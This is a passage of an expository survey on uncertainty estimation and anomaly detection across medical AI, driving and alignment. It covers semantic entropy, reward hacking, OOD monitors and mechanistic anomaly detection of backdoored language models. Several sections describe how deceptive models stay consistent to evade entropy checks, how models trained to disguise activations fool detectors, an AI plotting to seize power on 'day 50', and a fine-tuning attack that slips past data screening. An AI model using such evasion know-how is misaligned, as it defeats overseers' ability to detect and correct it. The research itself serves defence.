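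*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a paper on language models, has documented ties to both medical imaging and alignment. It cites the 2019 eye-scan paper for its test procedure, which treats an uncertainty estimate as a prediction of whether to trust the model's answer. It takes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from Kendall and Gal. It also cites the agendas by Amodei and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues as reasons for studying uncertainty, and thanks Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, for comments on drafts.

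The difficulty with language is that a model can say the same thing in many ways. An image classifier that hesitates between two classes is uncertain about something that matters. A language model that hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not. Kuhn and colleagues therefore measure entropy over meanings, in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A second, smaller model checks whether each answer implies the other, given the question.
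3. Add up the probability of each group and take the entropy over groups.

If p(g) is the probability of group g, the semantic entropy is −Σ_g p(g) ln p(g). For models whose probabilities are hidden, a simpler version sets p(g) to the share of sampled answers in group g.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" five times, giving "Paris" twice and "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris" and "Lyon" once each. Grouped by exact string, the answers have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and their entropy is 1.33 nats. Grouped by meaning, they have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and their entropy is 0.50 nats. If "Paris, of course" replaced "Lyon", the entropy over strings would stay at 1.33 nats, because there would still be four different strings, but the entropy over meanings would drop to zero.

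Kuhn and colleagues tested this on OPT, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. They report the area under the curve (AUROC), as in the eye benchmark, but here it is the chance that a correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than an incorrect one. It was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. On the trivia questions, the model's sampled answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone scored 0.79, so grouping answers by meaning accounted for most of the method's performance on that data set.

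*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to a wide audience through *Nature*. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over word sequences. The researchers also extended the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-documented people, which the researchers split into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 generated new answers to them. If these answers disagreed with one another or with the claim, the claim was suspect. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

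Monte Carlo dropout did not carry over to this work on language models. Kuhn and colleagues used a single unmodified model, because approximate Bayesian inference takes too much compute for the largest models, and the variation in answers came only from the random choice of words. They also left out mutual information, which isolates epistemic uncertainty, because it was too hard to estimate at that size. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either, so high semantic entropy can mean that a question has several good answers. A model asked several times to name a French river could answer Loire, Rhône, Seine, Garonne and Dordogne, and score as badly as one that was guessing.

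The general approach of sampling outputs and measuring their entropy carried over to language models, as did the way of testing it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise describe their work as adapting "classical probabilistic machine learning methods" to language models.

Researchers soon brought the method back to medicine. In 2025, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, by Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, tested it on 1,670 questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Gal and Jannik Kossen, another author of the *Nature* paper, worked on the study. GPT-4o answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a standard measure based on word probabilities. On 105 questions that specialists marked by hand, semantic entropy scored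 0.97 and perplexity 0.57.

The 0.97 is impressive but comes from a small sample. The grouping step also fully succeeded on only 30% of the questions, by a strict standard that required each group to have a single meaning and no two groups to have the same meaning. Even quite rough groups seem to be enough to show whether the answers disagree. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* already recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for hospitals, citing Farquhar and colleagues.

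### Yarin Gal's move into government

The UK government set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to study the most capable AI systems. Gal became a Research Director there and founded its Safeguards team, and he now advises the government's AI Security Institute, according to his profile, *Yarin Gal*, on the website of OATML, the Oxford group he leads. He is a clear case of a researcher who moved to work on these systems, but his methods had already been applied to language models when Kuhn and colleagues released their paper in February 2023, before the Taskforce existed.

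His later publications also don't suggest that he used the methods in his work on safeguards, meaning defences against misuse. His papers on that subject include AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for testing whether AI agents refuse them, a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, and several studies of attacks that get around such defences. He continued his research on uncertainty at the same time, mostly with different co-authors.

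One paper on attacks does use entropy, but to help the attacker. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, and screen those examples for harmful content. Gal and his co-authors showed that an attacker can get past this screening by hiding dangerous information in the choice between harmless answers that differ only in wording or meaning, because each example looks innocent by itself. The attack relies on the same kind of variation that researchers measure with semantic entropy as a warning sign.

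Judging by the public record, Gal brought his expertise in machine learning to the Safeguards team but not his best-known technique. A list of publications can't show what he advised inside government, however.

### Uncertainty in reward models

Alignment researchers often train a reward model on human judgements and then use its scores to train another system. The reward model is reliable only on outputs like those people have judged. Training pushes the other system towards whatever scores highly, including unfamiliar outputs that the reward model overrates, which is one way reward hacking arises. Epistemic uncertainty is relevant because it should be high on those outputs.

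An ensemble is the simplest way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Researchers train several reward models from different random starting points and compare their scores. They can then penalise outputs on which the scores disagree, for example by using only the lowest score. They can also use disagreement to decide what to ask people. In the 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, the researchers trained several reward predictors and showed people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. But ensembles, like Monte Carlo dropout, can miss errors, because models trained on the same judgements can all make the same mistake and so show no disagreement.

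Gal's own work reached reward models by way of medicine. It starts from a method called BALD, which chooses the examples that people should label next by looking for high mutual information. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that this quantity is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each sampled version of the model is fairly sure, which means the versions disagree. BALD was not designed for deep networks, but *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) adapted this kind of selection to them and tried it on diagnosing skin cancer from photographs of lesions, where every label takes an expert's time.

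In 2024 Gal published *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* with Luckeciano Melo and two others. It addresses nearly the same problem as Gal's earlier work on active learning, except that the expensive labels are now people's preferences between a language model's answers. Melo and his co-authors found that choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty alone kept picking near-duplicates, so they added a second criterion that spreads the choices out. Their method keeps the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, which semantic entropy had dropped.

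The method makes human feedback cheaper to collect, which is useful whether or not the resulting system is aligned. Another paper from the group comes closer to the alignment problem. Zihuiwen Ye, Melo, Gal and others studied reward models that check mathematical solutions step by step. They noted that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking and proposed an entropy measure of how unsure a model is about each step. They report that this measure beat earlier ones and made the checking more reliable.

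### Asking the model directly

Other researchers approached the same problem by asking the language model about itself. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a method called P(True), in which the model generates several answers, is shown them, and then judges whether a proposed answer is true. The probability it gives to "true" serves as its confidence. The researchers also trained the model to predict whether it would get a question right. Also in 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state its confidence in words.

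This work is mainly about calibration. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Semantic entropy instead ranks answers from less to more doubtful, and a score of 0.50 nats does not correspond to any particular probability of being right. Kuhn and colleagues tested ranking because calibration is impractical to measure for free-form answers. Measuring it would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the right answer.

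The two lines of work did meet, most clearly where the Oxford group drew on Kadavath and colleagues. Kuhn and colleagues reimplemented P(True) as a baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues did the same with a simplified version of the trained predictor. In the 2024 comparison, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698 and the trained predictor 0.687, both well below semantic entropy. These comparisons were not quite on equal terms. In 2023, for example, the Oxford group ran P(True) on models of up to 30 billion parameters with ten worked examples in the prompt, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had used 52 billion parameters and twenty examples. Farquhar and colleagues also noticed that P(True) seemed to improve as models grew.

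There is much less evidence that the 2022 papers drew on research on cars or medical scans. Kuhn and colleagues contrast both papers with their own probabilistic approach, and trace neither to work on images. Calibration is an old topic in statistics and general machine learning, so anyone working on language models could have learned of it there. The two lines of research probably share a common origin, and ideas passed between them only after both had been applied to language models.

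### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy detects variation in a model's answers, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set aside three kinds of error: misconceptions learned from the training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that these have different causes and need different remedies. They add that arbitrary errors must be common, since semantic entropy outperformed methods that could in principle catch the other kinds too.

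That is a fair defence of a tool for catching made-up facts, but the errors they set aside are the most worrying ones for alignment. A system that was misleading its overseers on purpose would have every reason to keep its answers consistent. Kuhn and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that their method gives no protection against deception.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) classes semantic entropy among detectors that depend only on the model's own distribution of outputs. If that distribution is concentrated on a falsehood, more sampling does not help, because further samples will only repeat it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines such errors as those where the model's main answer and 15 further samples all share one wrong meaning. Their semantic entropy is exactly zero, the same as for a correct answer the model gives every time, so no threshold can separate the two.

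The preprint *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* gives a rough idea of how common these confident errors are. When all ten samples fell into one group, specialists judged about 90% of the answers correct, so about one in ten of the answers that looked safest was wrong. The number of questions was small, but that is a high error rate for a clinic to accept.

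Some errors that look firm still show signs of uncertainty. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine models, with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, at the point where each settled on an answer. Depending on the model, 16% to 47% of the wrong outputs came after it had given the correct concept a probability of at least 20%. If each sample had a 20% chance of taking the correct route, ten samples would include that route about 90% of the time, and semantic entropy would reflect the disagreement. But in every model, the correct concept had a probability below 20% in more than half of the errors.

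Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct remedy in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They combined semantic entropy with a probe modelled on the work of Kadavath and colleagues. The probe is a simple classifier, trained on questions with known answers, that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer will be correct. The need for it was clearest with the Qwen model, where many trivia answers, both right and wrong, had zero semantic entropy. The probe gave many of the wrong ones a higher risk score. On those trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888 for Qwen, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. For Llama, semantic entropy did better, with 0.884 compared with the probe's 0.813.

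Phillips and colleagues also tested whether a system could keep its error rate below a set limit by declining to answer some questions, much like referral in the eye benchmark. On biomedical questions, the entropy measures could not get the Ministral model's error rate down to 15% unless it declined nearly everything. Adding the probe made stricter limits achievable. The combination generally beat entropy alone, but on the hardest set of medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. All four models had eight billion parameters or fewer and gave short answers, so it is unclear how much the combination would help in today's largest models.

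The probe can catch some repeated errors that semantic entropy misses, but unlike semantic entropy, it needs labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues had found that a similar predictor got worse when the questions differed from those it had learned from, so the probe may fail under distribution shift, as most of the eye-scan models did on images from India.

None of this tests deliberate error. Phillips and colleagues used trivia and medical questions, on which the models had no evident reason to mislead anyone. A probe trained on honest mistakes might also detect lies, since it uses the model's internal activity as well as its words, but that would need a separate experiment. Training the probe also requires someone who knows the right answers, and when a system is more capable than its overseers, they may not know them.

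## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input is unlike the training data and the model's answer therefore shouldn't be trusted. Epistemic uncertainty should also be high on such inputs, but a detector can work without estimating it. OOD detection is a general machine-learning technique that researchers in driving, medicine and alignment all adopted. One of its inventors, Dan Hendrycks, worked on both street scenes and AI safety, so part of its spread between fields is easy to trace.

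### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest class probability from the softmax:

MSP(x) = max_k p(y = k | x)

The detector flags x when this maximum softmax probability falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose a network classifies images as cars, cyclists or pedestrians, and the threshold is 0.7. A clear photograph of a car might get probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, and pass. A photograph of a horse-drawn cart might get 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and the detector would flag it.

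Like Gal and Ghahramani, Hendrycks and Gimpel thought this number was a misleading measure of confidence when read alone. They used it only to rank inputs, because familiar inputs tend to get higher maxima than unfamiliar ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and set the pattern for testing it, which is to train a model on one data set and use another existing data set as the unfamiliar input. Their baseline method was still not easy to outperform five years later.

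Two later methods matter for this history. Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018. They showed the network unrelated images during training and penalised it for being confident about them:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ H(U, p(· | x′))

Here x is an ordinary training image with label y, x′ is an outlier, U gives every class the same probability, H is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make the network unsure about other kinds of outliers too. But in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag kinds of random noise they had not seen before.

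Also in 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues measured distance inside the network. Let h(x) be the network's internal activations for an input, μ_c their average for class c, and Σ their covariance, which records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

A deviation of a given size adds more to the score in a feature that varies little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 units adds 25 to the score in the first and 0.25 in the second.

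Researchers usually report three measures. AUROC measures how well the detector's score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages, across thresholds, the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar. Unlike the other two, it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

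### The base-rate problem

That dependence matters a great deal in use. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Passed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% without lowering the detection rate. A car that checked ten camera frames a second at the 5% rate would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

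### Street scenes and a new scanner

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, first released in 2019, Hendrycks and several colleagues built their own test for driving scenes. They placed objects that were not in the network's training data into computer-generated street scenes, and the detector had to identify which pixels belonged to those objects.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR |
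|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.7% | 33.7% | 6.6% |
| Maximum raw score | 89.3% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.9% | 79.4% | 7.5% |

The best method here uses the network's largest raw score instead of its softmax probabilities. A softmax splits probability among similar classes, so a familiar object can look unfamiliar just because two labels fit it. Even so, catching 95% of the unfamiliar pixels meant flagging more than a quarter of the ordinary ones. The AUROC was near 90%, but the AUPR was 10.6%, which means that most flagged pixels were ordinary road, buildings and cars.

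*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018), by Jeffrey De Fauw, Joseph Ledsam and colleagues, shows how much an unfamiliar device can harm a medical AI system's accuracy. The system reads three-dimensional eye scans and recommends how urgently a patient should see a specialist. Its recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of patients scanned on the type of machine used in training, and for 46.6% of those scanned on another manufacturer's machine. After the researchers retrained one of the system's two networks with scans from the new machine, the error rate for that machine fell to 3.4%.

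This experiment did not include an OOD detector. Camila González and colleagues tested one on chest scans in 2022, using the Mahalanobis distance, and reported that it detected shifted scans in every setting they tried.

A new scanner is in one way easier to detect than a strange object on the road, because it changes every image. Suppose a detector flags 5% of scans from the old machine and 30% from the new one. The hospital can learn little from a single flag, but 30 flags among the first 100 patients, where staff expect about five, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A hospital can therefore learn a lot from a weak detector if somebody counts the alarms, but a car can't wait for more alarms before reacting to the object in front of it.

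### Monitors around a perception system

Safety engineers build the detector into a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the perception software during operation and triggers a corrective action. The monitor can examine the raw input, the network's internal activations or its output. Ferreira and colleagues stress that a monitor should be simple, so that it is more reliable than the system it checks. They complain that most research stops at detecting bad predictions, when engineers also need to work out which threats to expect, how the vehicle should recover and how to test the complete system.

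How a car should recover from an unfamiliar input depends on the cause. If a camera has faulty pixels, the car can switch to a backup sensor. If a pedestrian's winter coat confuses the detector, a second camera doesn't help, because it records the same coat. And if the network has no category for dogs, the car should take an action that is safe without classifying the dog ahead, rather than wait for a better classification.

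Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of whether a monitor is worth having:

- **Safety gain** is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety of a system with perfect perception minus that of the monitored system.
- **Availability cost** is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

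Suppose the model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor flags 80 of those errors and 90 of the correct answers. If each missed error counts as one unit of lost safety and each needless alarm as one unit of lost useful work, the safety gain from the 80 caught errors is 80/1,000, or 0.08. The residual hazard from the 20 missed errors is 0.02, and the availability cost of the 90 needless alarms is 0.09.

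Some errors are more dangerous than others. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement. They also allow for false alarms that could make the car less safe, for example by making it brake suddenly in fast traffic. To use their measures, an engineer has to state assumptions about how dangerous each kind of error is. An AUROC leaves these assumptions out.

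### From image benchmarks to the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks was an undergraduate in Chicago when he and Kevin Gimpel published the softmax baseline. They motivated it with the example of a medical diagnosis model that should pass difficult cases to a person, and cited the then four-month-old agenda by Amodei and colleagues on why it matters more widely to know when a model is wrong. Alignment research was therefore already influencing OOD detection when the field got its name.

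As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Hendrycks became known for benchmarks. He and Dietterich tested image classifiers on photographs degraded by fog, snow, blur and digital noise. This work reached safety engineers, and Ferreira and colleagues refer to it when they describe how bad weather and faulty sensors affect a car's perception. In 2021 Hendrycks led the agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and in 2022 he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In 2023 the center organised a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

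The 2021 agenda treats anomaly detection as part of monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people will have to run powerful AI as carefully as "high-reliability organisations" run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Operators in these organisations need early warning of hazards, which a detector can give if false alarms are rare. They also need to know where an anomaly came from and whether it matters.

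Anomaly detection might also catch misuse, because people with bad intentions have reason to try new methods when familiar ones are easier to catch. The detector could then switch the system to a safe fallback and alert a person. Of the agenda's twelve problems, only anomaly detection receives the highest rating for both importance and tractability.

Very little of this draws on driving. The stop signs and the Tesla talk appear in the part on robustness, which also suggests using a car's several cameras to expose doctored images. The part on hidden behaviour mentions Volkswagen, whose cars evaded emissions tests, as a precedent for systems that act differently when observed. The anomaly-detection part's only link to a driving laboratory is a citation of a paper on locating anomalies in images, co-written by Andrei Bursuc, who worked at valeo.ai, a car supplier's research group. Corbière (2022)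 thanks Bursuc for his advice in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a thesis partly done at valeo.ai. The thesis is about the same practical problem of catching both a network's ordinary mistakes and its unfamiliar inputs.

The material on organisations probably came from safety research through Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who worked on both subjects. The agenda cites his article on robust AI and robust human organisations for the claim that high-reliability organisations are relatively good at avoiding catastrophes. He had also written two of the cited machine-learning papers with Hendrycks, and he commented on the agenda's draft.

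The comparison is imperfect because operators of a nuclear plant know a great deal about how it works and can investigate an alarm, whereas someone who receives an alarm from a neural network often has little information to help them investigate. If 98% of alarms are also false, careful staff may reasonably stop checking them.

### Ordinary answers with unusual causes

A model can also misbehave on an input that looks normal. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for theoretical alignment research, proposed a different target for detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when its output is misleading.

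His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The diamond may appear safe because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with the cameras. Both predictions look the same. Mechanistic anomaly detection would separate them as follows:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appeared safe and really was safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, of why it predicts a safe-looking diamond in those cases.
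3. For a new prediction of a safe-looking diamond, test whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. Flag the case if it does not.

An ordinary OOD detector flags unusual inputs. ARC aims to detect unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary input and may be absent on a strange one.

ARC also proposed a cautious rule for a model with many reasons for the same prediction. Suppose reason k accounts for a share p_k of the training cases, and designers believe that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε. Any set of reasons S could then be the complete set of good ones if

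Σ_{k∈S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε) Σ_k p_k

The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 96% of training cases, a lock stops the thief in the other 4%, and ε is 1%. A set without the lock would explain only 96% of the cases, which is below the required 99%. Every acceptable set therefore includes the lock, and a new case that depends on it passes. If the lock had mattered in only 0.5% of training cases, the detector would flag a new case that depends on it, just as it would flag tampering.

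This rule depends on a usable definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a related obstacle, which is that current tools can identify the active features inside a network but not the active mechanisms.

### Borrowed or reinvented

The proposal cites no work on OOD detection, driving or medicine. It does compare its method with ordinary anomaly detection, which it presents as a familiar idea, without a source. Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, introduced it in an interview with Filan (2023) using the example of a factory quality inspector who discards any widget whose measurements are far from the average.

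ARC credits earlier work for one part, the task of detecting backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a trigger. Christiano writes that he first encountered the task in a paper by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt and another by Min Du, Ruoxi Jia and Dawn Song. Steinhardt and Song both regularly co-authored papers with Hendrycks.

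The people involved also had earlier contact, which rules out independent rediscovery. Christiano co-wrote the 2016 agenda, which discusses unfamiliar inputs, and Hendrycks and colleagues thank Xu for comments on their 2021 agenda. But there is no sign that ARC borrowed from research on cars or hospitals. ARC applied a common idea to a new object, which came out of its own work on latent knowledge, and took its test problem from machine-learning security.

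Other researchers soon connected the two lines of work. In 2023 Viktor Rehnberg of Chalmers University of Technology described a benchmark for mechanistic anomaly detection in a project registered with NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing organisation. He placed it under "Monitoring", one of the four headings in Hendrycks's agenda.

### Tests on language models

Mallen and Belrose (2023), of the research group EleutherAI, trained "quirky" language models that made systematic errors when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and otherwise answered questions correctly. A detector that had learned what normal answers looked like inside the model flagged the untruthful ones with an AUROC of 94%. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* presents this as an instance of Christiano's problem.

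The result did not hold up well on a harder version of the test. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that every normal prompt had contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without that name. They used 16 names for each kind of behaviour and tested the detectors on names and harder questions that were not in the detectors' training data. With the extra names, scores for the Mahalanobis detector on the Mistral model fell or failed to improve in every data set but one.

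On average, that detector had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The detectors did well on arithmetic, averaging about 0.9 for both models. On the other subjects, they averaged close to 0.5 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. Some of those failures are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama had not learned the faulty behaviour properly or because the easy and hard questions had very different answers. Judging whether a text is positive or negative had neither problem, but the average was still only 0.53. No detector worked for every model and task.

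Trying several detectors of this type would not have helped much. The Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two others that used the model's activations, so the three mostly succeeded and failed on the same data. Johnston and colleagues trace their Mahalanobis detector to earlier work on poisoned image models. OOD methods had thus reached alignment experiments with their source credited, but they came from general image classification research rather than work on self-driving cars or medical AI.

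In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tried a method that measures changes in loss instead of looking at activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss on a new answer and on a set of trusted examples. If the answer depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation is a warning sign.

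They tested it on language models with backdoors that produced a hostile sentence. The table gives AUROC for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Weight-change method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, later in training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography indicates a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
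| Model trained to disguise its activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The bottom two rows are the most relevant to alignment. When the trigger was a fact the model had to infer, the Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing. Training a model to hide the difference between normal and triggered activations also made the detector less effective. The weight-change method passed both tests, but the second test used a model trained to disguise its activations, and an attacker who knew about the new method might train a model to evade it instead.

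It also takes much more computation to run, and needs examples for which people trust the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a less demanding activation detector on every input and this method only on the inputs it flags. In the earlier example, two detectors that each caught 95% of anomalies and falsely flagged 5% of normal inputs would together raise the share of alarms that are real from about 2% to about 27%, provided that their errors were independent. Nobody has yet measured how independent they are.

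### Unfamiliarity and bad intent

A monitor that flags new behaviour would flag much that is harmless and miss some harmful behaviour that is not new. Safety engineers already make this objection to OOD detection. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar image can be safe and a familiar one dangerous, and they want researchers to judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. That works for road images with known labels, but it is harder for a system that may be deceiving its overseers, who may have no correct label for its intentions.

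Johnston's names are a small example of the problem. The early detectors succeeded partly by responding to an unfamiliar name, which had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

ARC conceded that its method might "work too well". If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever new defence would look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. In a comment on Christiano's Alignment Forum copy of the proposal, one reader argued that in the typical important case, we want a system to act for unusual reasons. Christiano replied that people could review the flagged cases, and that several sensors might help. A successful defence affects the camera and the vault's pressure plate through one common cause, which is that the diamond is still there, while a thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC had not turned this into a working method.

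Harmful behaviour with a familiar cause is a more serious difficulty. Filan asked Xu about an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then seize power. When it seizes power on day 50, it is still following the same plan. Xu answered that the check "is it before day 50?" was always true in training, so a different result should count as a new mechanism. But he admitted that the same rule would raise an alarm when a system trained in 2023 first encountered a date in 2024.

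Xu was more hopeful about cases from the same distribution as the training data. If a million examples contain no betrayal, a detector can flag every mechanism absent from them and still raise only about one false alarm per million uses. If the system would betray its users once in a billion uses, people would have to examine about a thousand false alarms for each real betrayal, which is still manageable. The estimate no longer holds once the world changes, and a capable system in general use will keep encountering situations absent from its training data.

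## Models that learn the wrong cue

A model can fail on an input that looks familiar if it learned to rely on the wrong features. Researchers in medicine, driving and alignment each described this problem between 2018 and 2022. In all three fields, models did well in training by using a cue that merely accompanied the right answer, and failed when the two no longer occurred together.

### The brake light

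Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network receives what the expert saw and learns to predict what the expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole picture, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but on the road the first network brakes only when the light is already on. It has learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause, an error the paper calls causal misidentification or causal confusion.

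De Haan and colleagues used the brake light as an illustration, but their experiments added a similar cue to five simple tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They trained networks on two versions of each task, only one of which included the expert's previous action in the input, for example as a small number on the game screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. But the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

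Experts often repeat their previous action, so a network trained to imitate them can predict the next action well by copying the last one. Once the network is in control, however, the last action is its own, so it can keep repeating a mistake.

The evidence from driving came from another team, Wang and colleagues, who had trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's recent path.

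| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but de Haan and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they call it strong. The number of collisions varied widely, and Wang and colleagues had not tested whether the network was copying its past actions. De Haan and colleagues note that a later study by Codevilla and colleagues confirmed the problem in realistic driving.

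### The hospital in the X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers trained a detector on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together and kept the Indiana images to test it on an outside hospital system.

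| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score at either hospital because the AUC compares every image that shows pneumonia with every image that does not. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to get most of these comparisons right. A rule that ranked images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

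Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

This showed that the cue was available, though not that the pneumonia detector used it. To test that, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the detector scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana figures are uncertain because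 only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is much firmer evidence that the detector used the hospital as a cue.

### Past the coin and through the wall

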